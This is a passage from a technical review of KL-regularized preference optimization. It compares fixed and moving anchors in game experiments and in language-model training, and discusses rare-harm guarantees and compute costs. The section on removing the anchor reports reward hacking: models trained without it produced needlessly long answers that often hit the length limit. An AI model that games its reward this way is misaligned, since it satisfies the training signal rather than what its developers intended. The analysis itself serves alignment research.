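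Most of these experiments also use the uniform policy as the anchor, which makes the KL penalty an entropy bonus. The uniform policy has no good behavior to preserve, so the experiments test convergence but not safety.

### Reaching the regularized equilibrium

Sokota and colleagues first tested magnetic mirror descent on four single turns from a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. The payoff tables ranged from 4 by 4 to 50 by 50, with payoffs between 0 and 1. They computed each equilibrium with a separate solver and gave the method the exact score of every action. With λ = 1/β, which gives the longest steps their theorem allows for such payoffs, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrank exponentially, and faster for larger β. Two older methods with similar guarantees converged more slowly. All three methods converged faster with steps longer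 than their theorems permit, so the theoretical limits were stricter than necessary for these games.

In a harder version, each player drew one action and learned only its payoff, so the players had to estimate the other scores. None of the three methods had a convergence proof for this setting. Sokota and colleagues shortened the steps over time and averaged the results of 30 runs, and all three methods still approached the equilibrium. Keeping a running estimate of each action's payoff appeared to speed up magnetic mirror descent, even though such estimates are biased. This is mildly encouraging for neural networks, whose estimates are also biased.

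Card and board games add sequences of moves and hidden information. Sokota and colleagues used four:

- Kuhn poker, which has three cards
- Leduc poker, which has six cards
- Liar's Dice, with four-sided dice
- Dark Hex on a 2-by-2 board, where players cannot see each other's stones

Of the four games, Kuhn poker is the smallest, with 54 nonterminal positions, and Leduc is the largest, with 9,300. Updates to a player's whole plan for the game, which the theorem covers, converged exponentially in all four. The solver could not compute the equilibrium for Liar's Dice or Leduc, so the experiments measured how much the players could still gain in the regularized game.

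The simpler approach updates the policy separately at each decision, as deep reinforcement learning does. It has no convergence proof, but with λ = 10/β it reached the corresponding regularized equilibrium in every game and at every β tested. The distance to that equilibrium fell roughly exponentially over long stretches but sometimes rose, so a temporary rise is not enough to conclude that a method fails to converge.

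### Weakening or moving the anchor

A fixed anchor leaves the policy somewhat exploitable in the unregularized game. Sokota and colleagues tried two ways to remove this exploitability and compared both with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard algorithm for poker-like games that repeatedly works through the game and shifts probability toward actions that would have done better. CFR's guarantee applies to the average of its past policies, whereas they evaluated magnetic mirror descent on its current policy.

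One way to approach an unregularized equilibrium is to anneal β. In Kuhn poker and Dark Hex, β fell as 1/√t while λ rose as √t. The other way is to move the magnet slowly toward the current policy. At each step, the new magnet was a geometric mixture with weight 0.95 on the old magnet and 0.05 on the new policy, while β stayed at 1 and λ at 10. Under both schemes, the current policy approached the equilibrium about as fast as CFR or faster. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best overall. In Leduc, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularized method had needed 200,000.

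The moving magnet sometimes converged much faster than the annealed one, probably because annealing limits the speed of convergence. With a uniform anchor and N actions, the earlier bound for preference games allows an opponent to gain up to β log N against the regularized equilibrium, so even a policy that tracks this equilibrium perfectly may improve only as fast as β falls. With a moving magnet, β can stay large because the penalty vanishes once the magnet catches up with the policy.

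Annealing also requires care with λ. For Diplomacy, Sokota and colleagues kept λ at 10 while β fell as 0.2/√t. CFR was ahead at first, but magnetic mirror descent tended to catch up in longer runs. The theorem covers this schedule only for the first 64 steps, even with the tighter constant L = ½. In the circular example with win rates of two in three, the policy would move closer to equilibrium until about step 187,000, then spiral outward because β would be too small to prevent it. (The 64 and 187,000 figures are original calculations.) Raising λ as β falls, as in the poker schedules, prevents this.

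*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between the two targets especially clearly. It compares its moving-anchor method with four others in a preference game with three responses. The gap from the unregularized equilibrium fell to around 10⁻¹¹ with COMAL, but stopped falling at a few hundredths with INPO, which keeps its anchor fixed. The gap stayed above 0.1 for mirror descent without an anchor, the related self-play method SPPO, and iterated direct preference optimization.

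Liu and colleagues conclude that only COMAL converges to the Nash equilibrium, which is correct for the unregularized game. INPO fell short for a different reason than the other three methods. It converged to the equilibrium of its own anchored game, as its theory predicts, while mirror descent and SPPO did not converge. INPO's result is a success for a developer who wants the anchor to influence the final policy.

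Wang and colleagues supported Magnetic Preference Optimization by showing that the current policy of standard deep reinforcement-learning methods converges poorly even in Kuhn poker, a tiny game. They used a language model to compare fixed and updated magnets directly, so the best evidence on that comparison in Kuhn poker comes from Sokota and colleagues.

### Small networks in preference games

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox with gradient updates to a policy's parameters. Their simplest game was rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one other with certainty. The anchor gave the moves probabilities of about 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06, and β was 0.01.

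A calculation done for this report puts the regularized equilibrium at about 0.346, 0.318 and 0.337, so the anchor has little effect on the target. The best opponent beats this equilibrium policy only 51.4% of the time. The anchor also does little to stop cycling. Near equilibrium, exact self-play would need a λ above about 4.2 to converge, compared with 0.46 for the milder circular example at the same β.

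Tiapkin and colleagues compared Nash Prox with EGPO, which takes an extra lookahead step, and Online IPO, which uses plain self-play. They ran each with exact and noisy gradients. Nash Prox and EGPO followed steadier paths than Online IPO. EGPO's extra step helped most at the beginning, and Nash Prox did better later. None of the three improved at every step, even with exact gradients.

The larger test was a synthetic game with 100 responses. Each prompt was a random 2-by-2 matrix that determined all the preferences between responses, and no single score per response could reproduce those preferences. The policy was a small neural network. The anchor was uniform, β was 0.01 and, for Nash Prox, λ was 0.1. Having only 100 responses made it possible to measure exploitability in the regularized game, and so to check progress toward the fixed target. That target is close to the unregularized equilibrium,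 since no opponent can beat it more than 54.6% of the time, again by the β log N bound.

| Method | Way of stabilizing training | Result over 25 random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | Penalty toward a slowly moving center | Lowest exploitability |
| Nash-MD | Mixed opponent and interpolated reference | Did not improve steadily |
| EGPO | A provisional step before each update | Did not improve steadily; the extra step was not enough |
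| Online IPO | None beyond the anchor | Did not improve steadily |
| Online DPO | None beyond the anchor | Diverged |

Online DPO is the least informative comparison because it assumes that each response has a score and was not designed to solve a preference game. The comparison with Online IPO is the most informative because that method differs from Nash Prox mainly in lacking the penalty toward the moving center. The result therefore suggests that this penalty helps a network reach the same fixed target. The evidence comes from only one family of games. Every method's learning rate was tuned over the same five values, but Nash Prox also had the speed of its center to adjust.

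The unsteady runs explain why the proof by Tiapkin and colleagues fails for small β, because the proof requires exploitability to keep falling. Tiapkin and colleagues regard the unsteady progress as direct evidence that self-play needs a minimum β, as their theorem assumes. But the card-game policies of Sokota and colleagues also moved away from their target at times and still reached it, so the runs don't establish that a minimum β is necessary or that the theorem's particular minimum is correct.

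The researchers also varied the speed of the moving center. They compared Nash Prox's usual moving average (a "soft" update) with replacing the center outright every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps (a "hard" update). Soft updates gave lower exploitability overall. A schedule that gave the newest parameters a weight of 1/(0.3t + 1) in the average at step t did about as well as the best soft speed, and its results depended less on choosing exactly the right setting. With this schedule, the center moves quickly at first and then slows down, so that by step 1,000 it reflects roughly the last 300 steps.

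Soft updates are therefore a sensible default, but the experiment does not show how strong the penalty should be, because λ was always ten times β.

### Deep learning in games with hidden information

Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks by self-play on 3-by-3 Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves. They modified PPO to use the two penalties of magnetic mirror descent, and they weakened the anchor and shortened the steps during training. Exact exploitability is hard to compute in games this large, so they estimated it by training an opponent for 10 million steps to beat each finished policy.

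Magnetic mirror descent had much lower estimated exploitability than ordinary PPO and neural fictitious self-play, an older method that learns an average policy. It also won its matches against both. PPO did not reliably become less exploitable with more training, although it limits the size of each step. This fits the theory that short steps alone don't prevent cycling. But Sokota and colleagues tuned the coefficients of magnetic mirror descent and left the other methods at their default settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

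With an ordinary reward and no opponent, the same modification made no clear difference. Magnetic mirror descent had a higher average score than PPO on four of six tasks (three Atari games and three simulated robot tasks), and PPO had the higher average on the other two. Each average came from only three runs, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The main alternative to a fixed magnet in this field is Regularized Nash Dynamics, or RNaD. When a player moves away from a reference policy, RNaD subtracts a penalty from that player's payoff and adds the same amount to the opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum. Like COMAL, RNaD periodically resets the reference to the current policy.

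Holeček and Lisý compared the two approaches in their work on NashDreamer, a system that learns a simulator of a game and trains policies partly on simulated play. They included magnetic mirror descent because it had been the strongest policy-gradient method without a learned simulator in an evaluation by Rudolph and colleagues, who used a fixed uniform magnet. Holeček and Lisý used its settings from that evaluation for every game.

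In small games, magnetic mirror descent converged faster than RNaD. The larger games were a 13-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Battleship on a 5-by-5 board. The table gives the sum of the estimated gains available against each player after 10,000 and 30,000 training batches. Lower values are better, and the ranges are two standard deviations across ten training runs.

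| Method | Anchor | Goofspiel, 10,000 | Goofspiel, 30,000 | Battleship, 10,000 | Battleship, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | Fixed | 0.83 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.31 | 1.02 ± 0.15 |
| RNaD | Moves | 0.74 | 0.36 ± 0.29 | 1.42 | 1.16 ± 0.18 |
| Magnetic mirror descent with NashDreamer | Fixed | 0.85 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 ± 0.16 |
| RNaD with NashDreamer | Moves | 0.47 | 0.17 ± 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.17 ± 0.26 |

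The Goofspiel results are consistent with the theory for a fixed anchor. Without the simulator, magnetic mirror descent improved only from 0.74 to 0.73 over the last 10,000 batches, while RNaD went from 0.45 to 0.36. However, nobody measured the distance from the regularized equilibrium, so the policy may have stalled for another reason, such as settings that did not suit the game. In Battleship, magnetic mirror descent did better than RNaD and was still improving at the end. Over training runs of this length, a moving anchor is not consistently better at reducing exploitability, even though only RNaD is guaranteed to reach zero eventually.

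All the figures in the table are lower bounds. Holeček and Lisý trained ten opponents against each side of each policy and kept the best result, but a stronger opponent might have gained more.

Training on an inaccurate simulator can hurt performance, and an inaccurate preference model poses the same risk. In Leduc poker, NashDreamer's learned simulator could not properly distinguish the possible deals, and with the standard settings both methods did worse than when they trained only on the real game. Adjusting the simulator's training recovered much of RNaD's lost performance, but the simulator still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

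Direct matches between policies can miss differences in exploitability. In Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý found no difference in win rate between NashDreamer's policies and those trained without it, although NashDreamer had roughly halved RNaD's estimated exploitability. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. A player who always chooses rock wins half the time against a player who chooses at random, counting ties as half a win, but loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper.

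## Experiments with language models

Nobody can compute the regularized equilibrium for a language model, because there are too many possible responses. Researchers instead generate answers to the same prompts with two finished policies and have a judge, usually a larger language model, pick the better answer. The win rate reflects the quality of a policy's typical answers, but it doesn't measure how close training came to its target and is nearly useless for detecting behavior that appears once in thousands of answers.

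Several studies test the two penalties by adding, removing or moving one of the references, but most also change something else, often the strength of the anchor.

### Adding a moving center

As in the small games, the comparison between Nash Prox and Online IPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the moving center. Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on example conversations and then trained it with each method on about 80,000 prompts. They updated only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise frozen model. A 2-billion-parameter preference model supplied the comparisons during training, and a separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results.

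Nash Prox won 56.3% of the time against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO, with a stated margin of 1.7 percentage points at the 99.9% confidence level. All three methods beat the starting model 93% to 94% of the time.

These leads are smaller than they look. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if its choice depended on the order. This happened in about 40% of comparisons. Counting those pairs as ties would lower the two win rates to roughly 53.8% and 52.1%. The margin may also be too narrow. The formula behind it implies about 13,000 consistent judgments, but there were only about 4,220 held-out prompts, so the comparison probably used several answers per prompt. The formula treats all the judgments as independent, and answers to the same prompt are not. (These are original calculations.)

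Tuning favored Nash Prox slightly. Tiapkin and colleagues tried three learning rates and three anchor coefficients for every method, then kept the configuration with the highest win rate against the starting model. For Nash Prox they also tried three speeds for the moving center, so they tested 27 configurations of it and nine of each other method.

More importantly, the best anchor coefficient β was 0.001 for Nash Prox and 0.01 for both baselines. Nash Prox always used a proximal coefficient of ten times β, so its total KL weight was 0.011, almost the same as for the baselines. But the total weight determines only the first exact step. If win rates stayed fixed, two exact steps would bring Nash Prox to the optimum for an anchor coefficient of about 0.006, and further steps would move it toward the optimum for 0.001.

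The baselines could also have used the weaker anchor, so it doesn't explain the result on its own. The search included β = 0.001 for Online IPO, which did better with 0.01. The moving center plausibly made a weak anchor usable, as the theory of the proximal point method predicts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a moving center stabilizes training, but it does not show that Nash Prox gives better answers than Online IPO at the same distance from the original model.

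Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model experiments because the available implementations were too slow. The results therefore don't show whether a moving center works better than a mixed opponent or a lookahead step.

He et al. added a second KL penalty to PPO. They trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers, using Qwen2-72B-Instruct both to provide rewards and to judge the finished policies on 1,000 test prompts.

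| Method | Total KL weight | Anchor coefficient | Mean reward | Wins against starting model | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.03 | 0.03 | 9.07 | 80.9% | |
| Dual-PPO | 0.02 | 0.006 | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

The methods differed in both their coefficients and their KL from the original model. PPO's anchor was five times as strong as Dual-PPO's and more than three times as strong as Dual-PPO-Clip's. PPO also made four passes over each batch of responses, while the dual versions made one pass with a learning rate three times as high.

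The version with clipping did best even though its proximal coefficient was only 0.001. PPO already had the same clipping, so the explicit penalty toward the recent policy was a very small change compared with the weaker anchor and the different training schedule. The penalty may even have had no effect, because PPO implementations usually calculate the KL part of the reward when they sample the responses, while the policy is still π_t and its log-ratio to π_t is zero. If He and colleagues did the same, and π_t was the sampling policy, Dual-PPO differed from PPO only in its weaker anchor and its schedule.

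As with Nash Prox, the method with two penalties worked best with a weaker anchor. He et al. tried coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02 for PPO but chose 0.03, which suggests that lowering the coefficient under PPO's own schedule would not have matched the dual versions.

He and colleagues also varied the total KL weight and plotted reward against KL. Both dual versions earned more reward than PPO at the same plotted KL, and the gap widened as KL increased. If the plotted KL is measured from the interpolated reference, as in the later plots for DAR, the plot makes the dual versions look better than they are. The effect could be large for Dual-PPO, whose anchor share α is 0.3. For Dual-PPO-Clip, whose share is 0.9, the distances from the anchor and from the interpolated reference differ by only about 10% to 20% once the policy settles, by this report's estimate. Its lead is therefore fairly good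 evidence of better optimization. However, the single pass and higher learning rate could have caused the improvement, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the moving center.

Wang and colleagues compared an explicit penalty with clipping more directly. In an ablation of MPO with a 2-billion-parameter model, they replaced the KL penalty toward the recent policy with clipping, and performance fell. This favors the explicit penalty, but it is one small experiment, and the size of the effect could depend on how tightly the clipping limits each step.

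### What the DAR results add

DAR, which turns the dual-KL objective into weighted fine-tuning, has the largest reported gains among the methods with two penalties. He et al. tested it on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, using two setups. In the first, they trained Qwen2-7B with rewards from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers. In the second, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5.1 was the judge. The table gives win rates against each setup's starting model, averaged over three training runs.

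| Setup and task | DAR | GRPO | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, summarization | 98.3% | 83.0% | 77.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2, helpfulness | 93.2% | 86.9% | 88.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2, harmlessness | 85.8% | 85.5% | 85.0% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5, summarization | 80.1% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5, helpfulness | 86.5% | 77.7% | 84.5% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5, harmlessness | 81.3% | 79.6% | 76.6% | 72.5% |

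This is stronger evidence than the Dual-PPO comparison because the judges were independent. Summarization accounts for about 70% of DAR's average lead over GRPO in the first setup. In that setup, the difference on harmlessness was smaller than the variation between runs. The first setup's figures are also somewhat optimistic for every method because they come from each method's best checkpoint.

DAR also did well with an ordinary reward model. He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on HelpSteer2 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, DAR beat the starting model 54.2% of the time after a correction for answer length, compared with 52.3% for RLOO and 50.5% for GRPO. Its answers were slightly shorter than those of either method, so length doesn't explain its lead.

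He and colleagues also built DAO, which optimizes the same dual-KL objective as DAR but uses ordinary policy gradients instead of weighted fine-tuning. DAO's reward collapsed during training. Dual-PPO didn't collapse in the same way, but its results varied much more between runs than DAR's. The comparison probably exaggerates DAO's instability, because DAO used DAR's coefficients without separate tuning and had no cap on its weights. Still, explicitly penalizing divergence from the recent policy was not enough to keep training stable, so much of DAR's advantage appears to come from how it carries out each update rather than from the objective itself.

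### Removing the anchor

If the two penalties have different effects, removing the anchor while keeping the moving center should leave each step short but let the policy drift. He and colleagues tested this with DAR on the helpfulness task by varying α while holding the total KL weight at 0.05. Lowering α improved performance and made answers longer. At α = 0, without the anchor, the model showed reward hacking. Its answers became needlessly long, and 8% had no end-of-sequence token, which means they reached the length limit.

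This result is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a penalty toward the recent policy cannot replace one toward the original model. Going from α = 0.1 to α = 0 raises the proximal coefficient only from 0.045 to 0.05, so the main change is the loss of the anchor. Excessive length is easy to notice, but the result doesn't show what happened to harmful behaviors that were rare in the original model.

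Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor from INPO and found a much smaller effect. They trained a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using new prompts in each. For every prompt, they generated eight answers and trained on the best and the worst. They ran the experiment once with a reward model choosing those answers and once with a preference model.

The evaluation of the policies uses three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard (a set of 500 technical problems) give win rates against reference answers. MT-Bench rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. Each pair in the table gives the result with the anchor first, then the result without it.

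| Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 37.6%, 35.4% | 34.7%, 33.6% | 8.27, 8.10 |
| Preference model | 42.6%, 41.6% | 37.8%, 36.5% | 8.43, 8.31 |

The anchor helped in all six comparisons, but the differences are small. If each question is treated as a simple win or loss, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 2.1 on Arena-Hard. Both versions answered the same questions, so the differences between them are somewhat more precise than this. The six comparisons come from only two pairs of trained models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across six separate experiments would be.

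Three rounds are too few to show much of an anchor's effect. In the first round, the anchor and the proximal center are the same model, so removing the anchor can change only the second and third rounds.

The coefficients make the comparison even less informative. Zhang and colleagues set the total KL weight to 0.005 and the anchor coefficient to a third of that, so β was about 0.0017 and λ was 2β. For the version without the anchor, they set β to zero and kept the total weight the same, which raised λ to three times the original β. The next table shows what exact updates with a fixed reward would produce. Each entry is the log-ratio, up to a constant, as a multiple of r(y)/β, where β is the original value in both columns.

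| Round | With the anchor | Without the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 3.33 |
| Limit | 1.00 | None |

By this report's own calculation, the policy without the anchor would, after three rounds, exactly match the one that the anchored version would eventually reach. The ablation stops there, just before the unanchored policy would pass that limit. With a larger λ, it would take even more rounds to see a difference. If λ is 10β and stays the same when the anchor is removed, the multiples after three rounds are 0.25 with the anchor and 0.30 without it.

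The calculation explains why the effect could be small, but INPO probably did not come close to these exact solutions. When the judge always prefers the same answer in a pair, the loss is lowest when the difference h between the winner's and loser's log-ratios is 100. The ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's would then be about 10⁴³ times larger than under the interpolated reference. Three short rounds with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ are unlikely to produce such a change, so the short training run itself may have kept the model near its starting point.

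DAR replaces its center after each online batch of 512, whereas INPO does so only twice before its final round. This may help explain why removing the anchor caused obvious reward hacking in DAR but only a slight decline in INPO. The two methods also differ in their losses, models and judges, so a longer INPO run without an anchor would be a better test of this explanation.

INPO also kept most of its lead over other methods without the anchor. SPPO, a self-play method without a fixed anchor, scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval with the same starting model and preference model. INPO led it by ten points with the anchor and by almost nine without it, when INPO scored 41.6%.

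### Keeping the original model's abilities

An anchor might still matter for abilities that training doesn't reward. Zhang and colleagues found no general decline on six academic benchmarks. The average score rose from 55.5 for the starting model to 60.0 with INPO, mostly because of gains in mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions. The score on a benchmark of difficult science questions fell slightly, from 30.2 to 28.9.

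They attribute the lack of decline in INPO and iterative DPO partly to the KL penalty. Their results support this only weakly, because SPPO, which had no penalty toward the original model, averaged 59.5, ahead of iterative DPO at 58.8. Including INPO without its anchor in this comparison would have tested the explanation directly, but they did not do so.

A second experiment shows that a nominally fixed anchor can fail to preserve an ability. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. INPO raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 24.8% to 41.8%, but its score on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 47.6 to 42.6. SPPO ended at 43.0, so the anchor gave no visible protection. This is unsurprising because, with β at about 0.0017, the penalty allows a very large change in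 the probability of any response that the judge prefers.

These benchmarks are still a poor substitute for measuring distance from the original model. A policy could keep its average mathematics score while becoming much more likely to give a rare harmful answer. It could also lose some mathematical ability without any change in its harmful behavior.

### Moving the anchor

MPO periodically replaces the anchor with the latest policy, and Wang and colleagues tested whether this works better than keeping the anchor fixed. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and trained it for three rounds on prompts about safety. In an ablation, the version with a fixed anchor did significantly worse than the version with a moving one. They see this as confirming that a fixed anchor leads only to the equilibrium of the regularized game.

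A simpler explanation is that the moving anchor was weaker. With a fixed reward and the same coefficient, three exact rounds with a moving anchor produce log-ratios three times as large as those from a fixed anchor. A fair comparison would therefore give the fixed anchor a third of that coefficient or compare the two policies at the same KL from the original model. In the practical algorithm, the same stored model serves as both anchor and opponent, so an ablation must keep updating the opponent to isolate the effect of fixing the anchor.

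The results show that moving the anchor over three rounds can make typical answers much safer when safety is the goal of training. Wang and colleagues used a separate cost model, which assigns lower scores to safer answers, and found steady improvement on both sets of safety prompts.

| Model | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost on HH-Harmless | Wins against starting model | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
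| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | | |
| After round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% |
| After round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% |
| After round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| No self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% |

GPT-4o judged the wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The percentages all match fractions of 83 questions, so this part of the evaluation was probably small. The last row shows training on the same number of prompts without self-play. It did worse than three rounds of MPO on all four measures, but its results were mixed compared with the first round alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent.

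None of this tests whether moving the anchor preserves safe behavior from the original model. The preference data and prompts directly rewarded safety, so lower costs show that training achieved its goal. A relevant experiment would involve training for something else, such as helpfulness, and checking whether harmful answers became more common.

Wang and colleagues tested general abilities in a separate experiment with Llama-3-8B. Over four rounds, the average score on six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0. The score on one multistep reasoning benchmark fell from 42.3 to 40.9, while the others rose or stayed nearly the same. A few changes of anchor therefore didn't cause a general collapse, but the method's limit on rare outputs loosens every round, so four rounds is a short test.

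The COMAL experiments also compare fixed and moving anchors. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using INPO to solve the game in each round of COMAL. With Llama, COMAL's lowest win rate was 60.2%, against iterative IPO. It won 64.2% of comparisons against INPO and 90.4% against the starting model. With Qwen, it won at least 56.8% of comparisons against every method tested.

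Liu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that updating the reference could let the policy drift and lose quality, and they present these results as evidence that it did not. However, the win rates come from the same kind of preference oracle that defines the training game, so they show that COMAL is good at producing responses that the oracle prefers, as a method aimed at the unregularized equilibrium should be. If the oracle wrongly prefers some responses, a policy that exploits the error will also win more often. Iterative IPO's strong result against COMAL suggests that the choice of moving-anchor method accounts for only part of the gain over older methods.

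### Choosing a mixed opponent

The original language-model experiment with Nash-MD dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. It used Nash-MD to train T5X-L, a small model by current standards, to summarize Reddit posts. A preference model with 3 billion parameters supplied the training signal, and PaLM 2 Large judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison.

In the experiments, the opponent ranged from the current policy to the starting model, with geometric mixtures of the two in between. A weight of 0 on the starting model gives self-play, and a weight of 1 trains the best response to the starting model.

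| Weight on starting model | Wins against self-play | Wins against standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 14.8% |

A small weight on the starting model worked best. The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 also beat the best response to the starting model 83.7% of the time. That best response's poor performance is robust, because win rates fall steadily as the weight rises from 0.375 to 1. The researchers suggest that the best response overfitted to one fixed opponent's answers, much as Wang and colleagues found in their experiment without self-play.

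The advantage over self-play is less certain. It disappears at 0.25 and returns at 0.375 for no obvious reason. Sampling error is only about 2.3 percentage points, so differences between training runs probably account for some of the unevenness. The researchers used the same hyperparameters for all the preference-game methods, without tuning each one separately. They present the experiment as an illustration, and it is weak evidence for ranking current methods.

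The Nash-MD experiment also doesn't test a penalty toward the recent policy. The neural-network version of Nash-MD forms a new mixture before every gradient step, using the current policy as the moving part. The trained policy has not yet moved away from that policy, so the penalty toward it has zero gradient, and only the penalty toward the starting model remains. The learning rate still keeps each step short, but no explicit term pulls the policy back toward a recent version, so the experiment shows only the effect of the mixed opponent.

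The researchers also tested opponents whose parameters were a moving average of the policy's past parameters. Both versions lost to self-play, winning 44.5% and 36.2% of comparisons. Nash Prox also averages parameters, but it uses the average as a proximal center and keeps the current policy as the opponent, so the poor result in the older experiment is not evidence against Nash Prox.

The same experiment shows how much a result can depend on the judge. Under the training preference model, with the KL penalties included, the self-play policy scored 74% against standard RLHF. Under PaLM 2, which was not used in training, it won only 48.9%. The KL terms and the separate reward model used for RLHF explain some of this gap, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about COMAL's win rates under its preference oracle.

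### Rare harms remain untested

No experiment appears to have directly tested the central safety guarantee, a limit on how much more likely any response can become, in a language model trained with two penalties. The experiments above measure rewards, win rates and average abilities. The longer answers DAR produces without an anchor are direct evidence of reward hacking, but they do not show whether a fixed anchor keeps a rare output's probability within the predicted limit.

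Ordinary test sets are too small to detect changes in rare behaviors. A sample of 1,000 answers, the size He and colleagues used, has a 37% chance of containing no example of a behavior that occurs once in a thousand answers. It would almost certainly miss a behavior whose frequency had risen from one in a million to one in 100,000.

The anchors in these experiments were also too weak for the limit to be meaningful. For an output with a one-in-a-million reference probability, the cap e^{1/β} restricts growth only if β is above about 0.07, and every coefficient in the table is far lower.

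| Method | Anchor coefficient β | Exact cap on the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO, Gemma experiment | 0.01 | About 10⁴³ |
| Nash-MD, summarization | 0.008 | About 10⁵⁴ |
| INPO, Llama experiment | About 0.0017 | About 10²⁶⁰ |
| Nash Prox, Gemma experiment | 0.001 | About 10⁴³⁴ |

Even with perfect optimization, rare harmful outputs could therefore have become common if the preference model strongly favored them. The models may have stayed much closer to their starting points, but that would have been almost entirely because of short training, small learning rates or a lack of reward for harmful answers, rather than the guarantee.

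A useful experiment would need an anchor strong enough for the cap to matter. Researchers could choose a set of bad responses, give them an artificially high reward, and train otherwise identical models with one penalty, with two penalties and with a moving anchor. Because a language model assigns a probability to any given text, they could calculate the log-ratio for each response directly from its probabilities before and after training, without waiting for it to appear in samples. Measuring broader kinds of harm, which can be worded in countless ways, would still require large samples or prompts designed to elicit them.

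Such a test could also determine whether the moving center causes extra drift. The comparison should include runs with equal anchor coefficients and runs with equal KL from the original model. With equal coefficients, a larger increase under two penalties would suggest the kind of accumulated errors that a large λ preserves. With equal KL, the same result would show that policies at the same average distance can have different risks in their rarest responses.

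## Running costs and published training recipes

A test that compares one penalty with two would also need extra computing resources for the second penalty. The amount depends mostly on whether the proximal center is the policy that generated the training responses.

### Memory and extra passes

PPO compares each new policy with the recent policy π_t without keeping a copy of π_t. While π_t generates a response, the software records the log-probability of each sampled token. Clipping needs nothing else from π_t, and neither does a KL penalty estimated from the sampled tokens. The anchor did not generate the responses, so developers have to keep a copy of it and run each new response through it once to get its log-probabilities.

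A frozen copy takes much less memory than the policy being trained. With the common Adam optimizer, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes for its weight, gradient and optimizer state, while a frozen parameter takes 2. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs roughly 128 gigabytes for the trained policy and 16 for each frozen copy, not counting memory for intermediate results. Scoring a response with a frozen copy takes one forward pass. Training on that response takes the equivalent of about three, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

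Nash Prox is the clearest case of a method that needs a third policy. Its center is a moving average of past parameters, which did not generate the responses, so it has no stored log-probabilities. By the same rough count, each update takes five forward passes instead of Online IPO's four. That is 25% more, not counting generation and judging, which often take longer than the update itself. The moving average avoids a much larger overhead by summarizing the whole history of the run in one copy.

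Low-rank adapters remove most of the added memory. Tiapkin and colleagues trained adapters of rank 16, which replace the update of a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two thin matrices together have 0.8% as many parameters. The anchor is then the base model with its adapter switched off, and the center can be a second adapter on the same base, but the extra forward passes are still needed. Averaging the two thin matrices separately also gives a slightly different result from averaging their products, which adds another approximation to the average that the theory describes.

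INPO doesn't need to keep either reference model in memory during a round's updates. It draws all of the round's responses before the updates begin, and neither reference changes within the round, so developers can score the responses once under the anchor and once under π_t, store the results and unload both models. DAR draws new responses at every step and therefore keeps its anchor loaded, but it doesn't need a value model, the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. He et al. report that DAR also worked with one response per prompt, and that it converged with half the annotations that online preference methods such as online DPO required.

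Stored log-probabilities are enough only when the penalty uses the sampled tokens. MPO sums the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, which requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a response of 1,000 tokens, storing these probabilities would take about 256 megabytes per response, so recomputing them is usually better.

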